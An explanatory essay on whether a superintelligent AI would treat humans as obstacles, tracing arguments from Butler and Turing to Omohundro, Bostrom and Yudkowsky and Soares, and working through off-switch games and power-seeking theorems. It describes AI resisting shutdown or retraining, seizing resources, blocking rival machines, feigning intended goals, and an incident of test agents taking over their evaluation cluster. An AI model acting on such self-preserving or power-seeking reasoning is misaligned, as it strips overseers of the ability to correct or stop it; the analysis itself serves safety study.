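# Whether humans would be obstacles to a superintelligent machine, and whether they could stop it

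## The question and where it came from

AI safety researchers, who work on keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, have long debated whether a machine far more capable than people would come into conflict with them, and whether people could stop it if it did. The novelist Samuel Butler voiced a version of this worry in 1863, before electronic computers existed.

Suppose a laboratory gives an AI system six months to find a better battery material. The system plans experiments, rents computers, sends orders to a workshop and reads the results. In the fourth month, an engineer looks at the bill and considers switching the system off that evening. If the system keeps running, it has an 80 per cent chance of finding the material. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the engineer switches it off, that chance falls to 40 per cent. An obstacle is anything, including a person, whose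 presence or actions lower the chance of reaching a goal. The engineer is an obstacle in this sense, despite bearing the machine no ill will, and even if the machine feels nothing.

Discussions of such cases tend to treat three questions as one: whether people would be in the machine's way, whether the conflict would lead to a fight, and who would win. Answering one settles little about the others. The arithmetic implies that the engineer is in the way, but the machine might respond by working faster or asking for an extension. Or it might do nothing, because its training never made it steer around off-switches. If it did resist, it might well lose, since the engineer has the keys to the fuse box. A machine able to defeat everyone on Earth might never have a reason to try. The catastrophe in its classic form happens only if people are in the way, a fight follows, and the machine wins.

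### The terms

A machine's goal is an outcome that its behaviour reliably steers towards. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, whether or not it is conscious or enjoys the game. A system is misaligned when its goals differ from what its developers or users intended.

A superintelligence is an AI system that substantially outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including science, strategy and persuasion. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a slightly stricter definition, under which the AI must substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent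 AI. They're Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people but have gained little from it. This reply refutes Kelly's conclusion but not his premise, since one species can be better than another at some abilities and worse at others. A separate argument is needed to show which abilities decide a contest.

Paul Christiano gives the clearest definition of takeover. He is one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In the Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, he described a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The definition doesn't require deaths or a battle. Christiano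 thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would consider the outcome the end of human self-determination even if everyone lived. This loss is often called disempowerment, which means that humanity lastingly loses the ability to shape its future, whether or not people die.

### Unintended goals, and why indifference is enough

The oldest explanation for why a machine would have goals that nobody intended is that people ask for the wrong thing. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for and starved because his food turned to gold.

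Modern training adds a further difficulty because developers do not write a goal into the system. They repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs score well, for instance by winning the approval of human raters. Several different goals can produce the same high score. A system that aims to help people and one that aims to get their approval will behave alike until there is an easier way to win approval than helping. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the argument made by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing critics of AI development. It gives the example of an AI that gains more power than it had in training and finds that drugging people makes them express happiness more reliably than serving them does. The summary also compares the goals that such training might produce with sucralose, an artificial sweetener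 that can satisfy a taste for sweetness despite being quite unlike sugar.

Language models may acquire goals in another way. Their developers first train them to imitate human writing, and the people who wrote it had goals. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell argues that a system trained to copy a goal-driven system will probably come to contain something like the original's machinery, including its goals. This seems plausible, but goals acquired from human writing would presumably include decency as well as ambition. These arguments show that developers cannot assume a system has the goals they intended, but they don't show which goals it has or how strongly it pursues them.

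A machine could harm people without hating them. *Human Compatible* gives the example of a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It induces tumours in every living person because that is the quickest way to run the medical trials, and its objective gives no weight to their suffering.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks found this sort of story incoherent, because a program clever enough to subvert human society would surely understand that it was causing people problems. Russell replied that the program might understand this and carry on anyway, since a problem for humans is a problem for the machine only if the machine's objective includes it. Russell is right that this is possible, but his argument assumes a machine that optimises a fixed objective, and developers now put much effort into training systems to act on their understanding of what people object to. Experiments are needed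 to find out how often this training fails.

### How the argument developed

In his 1863 essay *Darwin among the Machines*, Butler predicted that people would become "the inferior race" and called for the destruction of every machine, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments. A character in his 1872 novel *Erewhon* warns that human bondage will arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", so the idea that machines could take over without a fight dates back to the beginning of the subject.

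Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up this idea in a Manchester lecture in 1951. He said that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. In a BBC talk that May, *Can digital computers think?* (1951), he raised the possibility of keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that even then people should feel greatly humbled as a species. *Human Compatible* reprints both remarks. They are almost entirely about whether machines or humans would prevail, and Turing gave no reason why a machine would come into conflict with humans in the first place.

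Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described one way people could fail to stop a machine. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after ten to twenty hours of learning. Wiener concluded that machines can escape their makers' effective control without surpassing them in general. He worried that a machine could pursue its programmed purpose faster than people can follow, so that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt an owner who learns six months late that production should have stopped. In this account, the machine does not resist being turned off, but people don't use the switch in time.

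Wiener also wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He softened this by adding that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain did better than the machine.

The statistician I. J. Good explained how that reserve might vanish. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes his conclusion that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that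 it is "docile enough". Yet Good's paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early.

By 1970 Good had also thought about the power supply. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, the machine recommends its own operators, suggests paying them well, and later replaces them with robots so that nobody can switch it off. Unlike in Wiener's factory, the machine acts against the people at the switch, but Good did not really explain why the machine would do this.

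That reason came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008) used a deliberately harmless example, a chess-playing robot, and argued that if it is built without special precautions, it will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) put the reasoning more briefly. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play once it is off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro reports that some lecture audiences shouted at him about this logic, while a nine-year-old nephew followed it easily. He allowed that careful design could prevent the behavior.

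The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline from the German university KIT, lists three theses that support this conclusion. The first is that a superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. This means a clever machine isn't necessarily kind, but because the thesis is only about what is possible, it gives no probability that any particular machine will be dangerous. The third, the instrumental convergence thesis, generalizes Omohundro's point. It holds that very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same intermediate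 ones, such as staying switched on or gaining resources.

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) defines the "gorilla problem" as the question whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines of substantially greater intelligence. The name refers to gorillas, whose ancestors accidentally gave rise to the human lineage around ten million years ago and whose future now depends on what humans allow. The comparison, which is still in use, illustrates disempowerment well because gorillas are alive and humans reduced them to dependence without having to hate them. It is weaker as evidence about machines, because the gorillas' ancestors had no say in what humans would come to want, whereas developers choose the training, can test the result, and can decline to build it. Russell would be unlikely to deny this, since he offers the comparison as a statement of the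 problem and spends much of his effort on how to design machines differently.

Six years later, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) made the starkest version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that sufficiently intelligent AIs will develop persistent goals that are only loosely related to their training and at odds with human survival. They regard conflict as nearly inevitable, and they expect a superintelligence to win it as easily as chess programs now beat the best human players. The book answers all three questions confidently in a single argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply written for the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that their critics have no standard argument and no single text that anyone could respond to. The complaint has some merit, because Turing, Wiener and Omohundro all feared a loss of control, but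 for different reasons. An objection that refutes one of them may not apply to the others.

### How near the question is in late 2026

In 2019 Russell was still answering the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had likened fear of superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Expected timelines have since shortened considerably. In a statement last revised in December 2025, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, told the Toronto audience in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). AI has already automated much of the work of mathematics, and Christiano expects the same to happen to AI research itself, with much faster progress within a year or two and then,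 perhaps, billions of agents better than the best humans at almost everything. He sees a "high risk" of takeover within three years, though this is a personal judgement, not the result of a quantitative model. Part of his evidence is an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI took over the computing cluster that was running their evaluation. He thinks it unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except mainly that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or try to take full control.

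## Why people might stand in a machine's way

The argument that a far more capable machine would have reason to treat people as obstacles doesn't depend on guessing the machine's ultimate goal. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that drivers head for very different places, yet almost all of them stop for fuel at some point.

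Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, listed five intermediate, or instrumental, goals that he expected sufficiently intelligent systems to share: staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, calls such goals drives, which he defines as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

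People do not appear on Bostrom's list. They come into the argument because they can interfere with the items on it. Written out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. The machine has an open-ended goal, meaning that there is always something more it could do to make success likelier or larger.
2. It chooses actions by predicting how they will affect that goal, and it predicts well, including what people will do.
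3. For most such goals, success is likelier if the machine keeps running with the same goal, has more resources, and faces no competitor of similar power.
4. People might switch the machine off or retrain it, they hold resources that it could use, and they might build a competitor.
5. Therefore, people lower the machine's chance of success.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a new machine depends on people for electricity, repairs and spare parts, and would soon stop if everyone vanished tomorrow. People lower its chance of success only compared with an imaginary world in which they keep doing this work but can no longer do the things in premise 4. The obstacle is therefore a small set of human abilities, which the machine could deal with in ways other than killing the people who have them.

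Even if people are in a machine's way, it does not follow that the machine would act against them. MIRI imagines a machine whose goal is to move a ball up a hill, and holds that people who get in its way are obstacles in the same sense as a wall. But walls are usually gone around, not removed. The machine has reason to act against people only if it can remove the obstacle and gain more than it loses by doing so, and if none of its other goals count against it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) writes that agents with problematic objectives would "plausibly" have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans. Separate premises of his argument cover whether some systems would in fact seek it, and whether this would end in the full disempowerment of humanity.

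Two versions of Wiener's bottle factory serve as test cases here. In the first, a machine called the caretaker has the goal of keeping a single bottle factory running for a hundred years. In the second, a machine called the maximiser has the goal of making as many bottles as possible, with no upper limit and no end date. In both versions, the machine is far more capable than people and has no other goals.

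### The off-switch and retraining

Omohundro writes that when nervous onlookers ask about safety, roboticists commonly answer that one can always unplug the machine. If the chess robot in his example predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has reason to kill the roboticist, because a goal that mentions only chess gives no negative weight to murder. This argument passes over a gentler option that Omohundro describes a little later. A system can copy itself to other places, and with many copies it has much less reason to prevent any one of them from being unplugged.

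Retraining is a different threat because the machine would keep running but pursue a different goal. If the chess robot were retrained to play checkers as well, it would play less chess, which is a loss by the standard of its current goal. MIRI concludes that developers who get the goal wrong may be unable to correct it later, because a machine that is already powerful will have reason to subvert the correction. Omohundro allows some exceptions, such as a system facing destruction, which would do better to accept a change that preserves part of its original goal.

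The danger is presumably greatest when a shutdown is close. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a self-preserving system that knows a new version will replace it could have an urgent reason to act against people, even if it isn't certain its plan will work.

Both bottle machines do better by staying on, but how much better depends on who would take over. The owners of a bottle factory usually want it to keep running. If they would manage it nearly as well as the caretaker does, switching the caretaker off lowers the chance of a full century by a few percentage points, and a risky act of resistance could easily lower it by more. The maximiser would lose nearly everything by being switched off, because its owners want only as many bottles as they can sell, and almost all the bottles it could have made would never exist.

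### Land, energy and matter

People would be in the way even if they couldn't stop the machine, because they use things that it could use. This kind of conflict can arise even when goals are compatible. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Everything could be a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are probably at odds.

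Omohundro's chess robot would benefit from money for books and tutors, which gives it a reason to rob banks. He puts trade first among the ways a system might obtain what others own, followed by manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Getting resources early also helps, because the system can use them for longer and keep others from taking them. MIRI extends this reasoning to air, sunlight, water, food and the human body, which all consist of matter or energy that could serve some other purpose.

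The caretaker needs sand, gas and replacement parts, in quantities that people already supply. A reserve stock and a backup generator would improve its chances, but a tenth generator would add almost nothing. It competes with people for resources about as much as any other factory does. For the maximiser, every hectare of wheat is land that could hold another bottle plant, however many plants it already has.

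Most of the matter and energy within the maximiser's reach lies beyond Earth, but it could go there and still use Earth as well. In the supplement's *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to how people treat chimpanzees. People have plenty of space, and many of them care about chimpanzees, yet they destroy chimpanzee habitat because they can take it in addition to what they already have. Leaving people alone would mean giving up little, but the machine would still need a reason to do it.

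### A rival machine

Suppose that no one can switch the machine off, because it has copies everywhere and its own power stations, and that no army could hurt it. MIRI argues that people would still be a threat, because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals, as they had already built the first. They could remain a threat for as long as they kept advanced chips, the factories that make them and the knowledge of how to train AI systems on them, much as a defeated country with no army is still a military problem if it has a working arms factory.

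People could remain an obstacle long after the off-switch had stopped mattering, because they could build a rival machine. The stronger a machine is, the less anyone can threaten it by trying to switch it off. But a rival's strength depends little on the strength of the people who build it, since people also built the first machine, which is stronger than they are.

A rival might destroy the first machine or, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, only force it to share. If a peaceful rival claimed half of the reachable universe, the maximiser could make only half as many bottles. The caretaker would lose nothing unless the rival's half included the land under the factory.

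A rival built later might pose little threat, because the first machine would have had months or years to improve itself and gather resources, and could perhaps crush any newcomer. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the machine could permanently remove humanity's ability to create competitors, or gain such an advantage that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. They add that such an advantage may be unattainable if some attacks always take substantial resources to defend against. So whether people would remain a threat indefinitely depends on the balance of attack and defence between superintelligent machines, which nobody knows much about. If defence takes few resources, people matter as potential builders of rivals only early on, while the first machine's lead is small.

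The problem could be pressing in that early period. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a deadline that the machine does not control and that might push a young system to act prematurely. The deadline would be close if several laboratories were working on similar systems a few months apart.

A modest goal doesn't guarantee a peaceful machine, because the machine's best course depends on how dangerous people are to it. To use invented numbers, if people left alone have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of building a rival that would close the bottle factory, the caretaker has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through its century without doing anything, since 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times is roughly 0.90. It could instead try to take away people's ability to build rivals. If the attempt worked, the factory would be perfectly safe, and if it failed, people would shut down both the machine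 and the factory. The attempt is therefore worth making only if it has a better than 90 per cent chance of working. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the chance of getting through the century peacefully falls to about 37 per cent, and the attempt is worth making if its chance of working is better than that.

The maximiser's goal has no end date, so even a small yearly risk of meeting a rival adds up. At 0.1 per cent a year, its chance of never meeting one in ten thousand years is only about 1 in 22,000. It would therefore do better to act at quite poor odds than never to act. But it also has a reason to wait, because a ten-year delay carries only about a 1 per cent risk of meeting a rival, and ten years of preparation might improve its odds by far more. The urgency that Yudkowsky and Soares describe arises only when the yearly risk is high, for example because another laboratory has nearly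 finished building a rival.

Neither machine would have to kill anyone to solve this problem. Know-how is hard to remove, since it sits in libraries and in people's heads, but it is of little use without hardware, which a machine could control. To prevent anyone from building superintelligence, MIRI wants governments to track the relevant chips, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and be able to shut projects down. A machine in charge of the world could run much the same regime, and could presumably enforce it better. People would keep their farms and concert halls but would never again be able to build anything that could challenge the machine.

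Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, would count this as a defeat. His definition of defeat, in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* on Cold Takes, doesn't require deaths, like Christiano's definition of takeover, and it includes machines that simply "contain" people. The argument from rival machines most directly supports this kind of disempowerment.

A group of machines could have the same reason as a single one to prevent new rivals. Some people hope that several superintelligences would keep each other in check. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a coalition which had already agreed how to divide the available resources would not want to divide them again with newcomers. That seems right, at least for machines that want as much as they can get. It is less clear that a rival would have different goals. Karnofsky suggests that common training methods might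 give AI systems from different developers much the same aims, and a second bottle maximiser would be an ally of the first. But similar aims don't always make allies, since two systems that each pursue a high rating for themselves may still have good reason to fight each other.

### What extinction would further require

People could stand in a machine's way without being wiped out. The machine would have reason to kill them deliberately only if killing them took fewer resources or worked more reliably than containing them, and if it could do without their labour. Bengio and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a self-preserving system might first end its dependence on people and then eliminate them, because only their complete absence would guarantee that they could never disable it.

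People might also die as a side effect of a superintelligence's expansion. MIRI expects a superintelligence to build self-replicating machinery exponentially, and thinks the waste and heat could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. It compares people to crabgrass at a construction site. In this case people would not be obstacles, and whether they posed a threat would make no difference. The scenario requires a machine that expands very fast on Earth and doesn't act to keep people alive.

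Both versions assume that the machine's goals give it no reason to spare people that outweighs the resources this would take. Those resources may be extremely small. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Soares, one critic estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of present-day humanity's resources is about $100 a year. The critic concludes that even a tiny preference about people, for or against, would outweigh any incidental effects of grabbing more resources, and that the debate should be about whether machines would have such a preference.

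Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this possibility in the supplement's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They doubt that a machine would pick up preferences from whatever concepts it met in training, which they regard as a human quirk. Even if it did, and set aside a billionth of the universe for "free people getting what they want", they expect its other preferences to distort the result. Just as people who love nature might remove its more agonising parasites if they could, a machine that wanted to preserve humanity might edit the humans. It might hold them forever to the moral views of the 2020s, or move their minds into a simulation where the first person to master the environment becomes a permanent dictator.

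These outcomes are grim, but people still exist in most of them. The reply is a much stronger argument that people would lose control of their future under a machine that cared about them slightly than that they would die out.

Grace also objects that a machine's values might differ from human ones without being deadly. People disagree with each other even after long reflection, so human values cover a range, and a slightly misaligned machine's values might fall within it. She also asks why training should produce large errors. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, because leaving out one component, such as the desire for novelty, would turn the best possible future into the same perfect day repeated for ever. Grace answers that one could call human faces fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators trained on many faces hardly ever leave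 out the nose. A whole component is more likely to be left out when somebody writes down human values from memory than when a machine learns them from many examples.

The supplement does not really defend the missing-novelty case as a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers skilled enough to load every value but one would almost surely be skilled enough to stop the machine before they had finished. Their main reply, in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, is that learning what people mean by "kindness" differs from steering towards kindness. They think a tangle of internal forces drives present systems, and mention chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic. The reply is much like Russell's to Brooks, and it answers the comparison with faces well. It doesn't establish their further claim,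 in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, that even small differences would lead AIs to prefer a world without people.

Grace herself acknowledges that her objection would fail if training accidentally produced a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goal, since its real goal could be almost anything. If training mostly produces systems whose goals are close to the intended one, a smaller error gives a machine less reason to resist correction, because people have less to correct, but this reassurance doesn't extend to systems that only pretend.

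### Goals that are limited or soon satisfied

The caretaker has a limited goal and might still attack people if they were dangerous enough to it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that truly limited goals would be rare. People want only a limited amount of oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but nobody with enough air keeps stockpiling it. But the same person still wants other things, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their reply on satisfaction that a single preference that can never be satisfied makes the whole set insatiable. Even a superintelligence whose only goal was to paint one car red could spend more energy on making sure the car was red, and then on defending it against anyone who might paint it blue.

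The red car example is weaker than its proponents suppose, because it works only if taking over the world requires almost no resources and carries almost no risk. A machine that is already 99.9999 per cent sure of having its car can raise its chances by at most one in a million by taking over. If the attempt is more likely than that to lose it the car, it isn't worth making.

Grace makes this point about goals in general. She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would no doubt help, but it would take such enormous resources that she never considers it. She accepts that takeover would probably be easier for a machine, but she doubts it would be so much easier that a laughable plan would become the best one for almost every goal.

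Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably respond in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* that modest behaviour may only reflect a lack of options. Many people who seem lazy start grabbing resources when they play a board game, and few of them have had the chance to make a billion dollars with little effort. So the two sides disagree mainly about how difficult and risky takeover would be, which depends on how much superior ability helps in winning contests. For a machine with the maximiser's goal, takeover might be worthwhile even if it were very difficult and risky.

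A goal may also be limited in time. Someone whose main goal is to win the timed chess game in front of them wouldn't benefit from amassing resources to invest in better chess. Grace observes that people seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so developers may have little commercial reason to train machines that do. But Karnofsky describes how ambitious goals might emerge without anyone wanting them. Suppose a system secretly aims to double its computing power. It works well while it waits for an opportunity to do so. Once it succeeds, it stops being useful, and its developers replace it. After many such rounds, the systems still in use have goals that are hard to satisfy, and at some point controlling the world would help achieve those goals.

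He offers this as a stylised story and says he finds it less convincing than the rest of his case. The story leaves out that the same selection would also favour a system that aims only to do well at whatever task it has been given. Each new task renews that goal, and none of them requires a takeover. Experiments are needed to find out which kind of system training would favour.

Developers might even be able to make use of limited goals. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that an unintended preference that is easy to satisfy becomes dangerous when evading the developers' control is the best way to satisfy it. Developers should therefore satisfy it themselves, much as feeding people removes their need to steal food. This would weaken the first two reasons for conflict, over the off-switch and over resources. It would do less about rivals because,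 as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a fully satisfied machine could still lose what it has to another machine that people build later.

### Systems that do not maximise anything

Premise 2 describes a machine that judges every possible action by its effect on the machine's goal. Grace doubts that a capable system must work like this. A strict utility maximiser always takes the action with the best expected result by a single consistent measure. No physical system can do all the calculation this requires, so real ones fall somewhere on a spectrum. She puts an ordinary thermostat at one end. A system far along the spectrum would take every worthwhile opportunity to keep a room at 68 degrees, including upgrading the house and building a mining empire.

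Many useful machines might be much more like the thermostat. Grace imagines a household robot made of an enormous number of fixed responses, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It reliably tidies the house, but it doesn't search for new ways to do so, and nothing pushes it to become more consistent. She also imagines a system that plans business strategy for Walmart competently but never considers manipulating everyone's brains, because it wasn't designed for that kind of behaviour. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways, and buyers of AI may feel the same. If maximisers tend to do damage, companies also have a commercial reason not to build them.

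MIRI replies that because plans often go wrong, a system can finish long and difficult tasks only if it anticipates obstacles, finds ways round them and keeps trying. Stockfish, the leading chess program, does this within chess. If an opponent blocks one plan, it immediately finds another. MIRI argues that the mechanism which makes a machine useful over long periods would also make it work around people who interfere. This is the strongest argument against Grace's picture, and it has become stronger as companies sell agents that work for days. Even so, a system that persists at a task need not consider every possible means, just as an engineer may try forty battery designs without ever thinking of robbing a bank to fund another.

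In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think it would be hard to train a capable machine to be lazy. Even a very lazy person might well create a hard-working servant if given the chance, and a lazy machine might likewise build one that isn't lazy. They also predict that training would produce only superficial laziness, which would not last in a system clever enough to cure cancer. Their deeper reason is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure than "push a little, but not too much, and build nothing that pushes harder". This is an intuition about which structures training would find, and they offer it as a lesson from past research on the problem. The servant is a real difficulty for anyone who relies on laziness alone, but a machine could also have a standing rule against building other machines, as many organisations have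 rules against hiring without approval.

Grace adds that much of the standard argument applies equally to corporations. They are goal-directed, their goals differ from those of society at large, they seek power, and they can do far more than any individual. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end the world. She expects some people to answer that corporations are made up of humans who can restrain them, or that they are not clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. In that case, she says, people making the argument about machines have to state those conditions. The condition about humans is easy to state, since a company that set out to eliminate humanity would need its staff's help, and a sufficiently capable machine might not. The coherence condition is harder, because she doubts that machines will be coherent either. She concludes that existential risk from AI is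 a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

Some writers cite theorems about expected utility as evidence that any sufficiently intelligent system would have to be a maximiser of some sort. Karnofsky, who shares their worry, suspects there is something important in this idea, but says that despite much discussion nobody has convinced him of a version he could state compactly. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis with decision theory and finds that an instrumentally rational agent would have some bias towards preserving its desires, even if they were randomly selected.

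## What formal models say about shutdown and power

Omohundro's argument about the chess robot and most replies to it are informal, so it is hard to tell which assumption leads to the conclusion. Two mathematical models make the assumptions explicit. One shows when a machine would let a person switch it off, and the other shows how many different goals would give a machine reason to stay on. The models seem to reach opposite conclusions, mainly because they assume machines with different goals.

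### A machine that leaves the switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action and a human who can switch the robot off. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which has a payoff of zero. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know exactly what that is.

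Suppose a robot assigns a 60 per cent chance to an action being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows whether the action is good or bad for her, she will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot does best to let her decide whether to switch it off.

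Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of the expected gain from the good case (0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected loss that the human prevents in the bad case (0.4 × 20 = 8). The proof resembles the one showing that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker, since the robot learns from the human's choice whether the action is good. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure that the action is good does slightly better to wait, with an expected value of 9.9 rather than 9.7.

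All this depends on a link between the human's choice and the robot's goal. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. When interruptions are random, the value of waiting is a weighted average of the values of acting and of being off, so it can't be higher than the better of the two.

The bottle maximiser treats being switched off by its owner the same way as being disabled by lightning. When she presses the switch, she reveals that she has enough bottles, but the machine's goal gives no weight to what she wants. The model therefore doesn't refute Omohundro's argument for machines of this kind. In the model, a machine has no reason to resist shutdown if its goal is to serve a person whose wishes it doesn't fully know, but developers would first have to give it that goal.

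### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and the human wrongly stops it one time in ten. Waiting is worth 9 on average and acting is worth 10, so the human is an obstacle to the robot even though its only goal is her own good. More generally, a robot that thinks it knows exactly what an action is worth does best to wait only if the human never errs.

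Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off-switch, because the car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor. The example is convincing, but its reasoning is uncomfortable because a superintelligence might judge adults much as the car judges the toddler.

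Most real cases lie between an infallible human and a certain robot. Suppose the robot has its original 60–40 belief, and the human wrongly blocks one good action in ten and wrongly allows one bad action in ten. Waiting for her decision is then worth 4.6, far better than the alternatives. The robot would do better to switch itself off only if she were wrong more than 43 per cent of the time. But the more confident the robot becomes, the less it can learn from her. With the same one-in-ten error rate, once it is more than about 95 per cent sure that the action is good, it does better to act without asking her.

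Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, the advantage of waiting is σ²r − |μ|c. Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value, σ² is its uncertainty about that estimate, r measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its true value, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage grows when the robot is more uncertain or the human more perceptive, and shrinks when the robot has a stronger opinion or the human overrules it more often.

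Later work relaxed the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) modelled imperfectly rational people who signal their preferences to the machine. It again found that a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain what the person values.

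Developers can't simply make a machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want can't pick useful actions to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, excess uncertainty made the robot less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that their model leaves out any source of information for the robot other than the human's decision. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. A capable machine would presumably have many such sources, including everything people have written about what they want.

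### Counting outcomes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) assumes almost nothing about the machine's goal, whereas the off-switch game assumes a helpful one. The paper examines what behaviour would be best for achieving most goals. It uses a standard framework, the Markov decision process, in which a machine moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal machine picks the course of action with the highest total reward, or the highest average reward if only the long run counts.

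"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measures it by how well an optimal machine would do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a machine stuck in one state can expect an average reward of 1/2, while a machine that can settle in either of two states can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

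In a toy case, shutting down leads to one permanent end state, while staying on lets the machine choose among nine others. The reward for each of the ten states is drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best in 90 per cent of cases.

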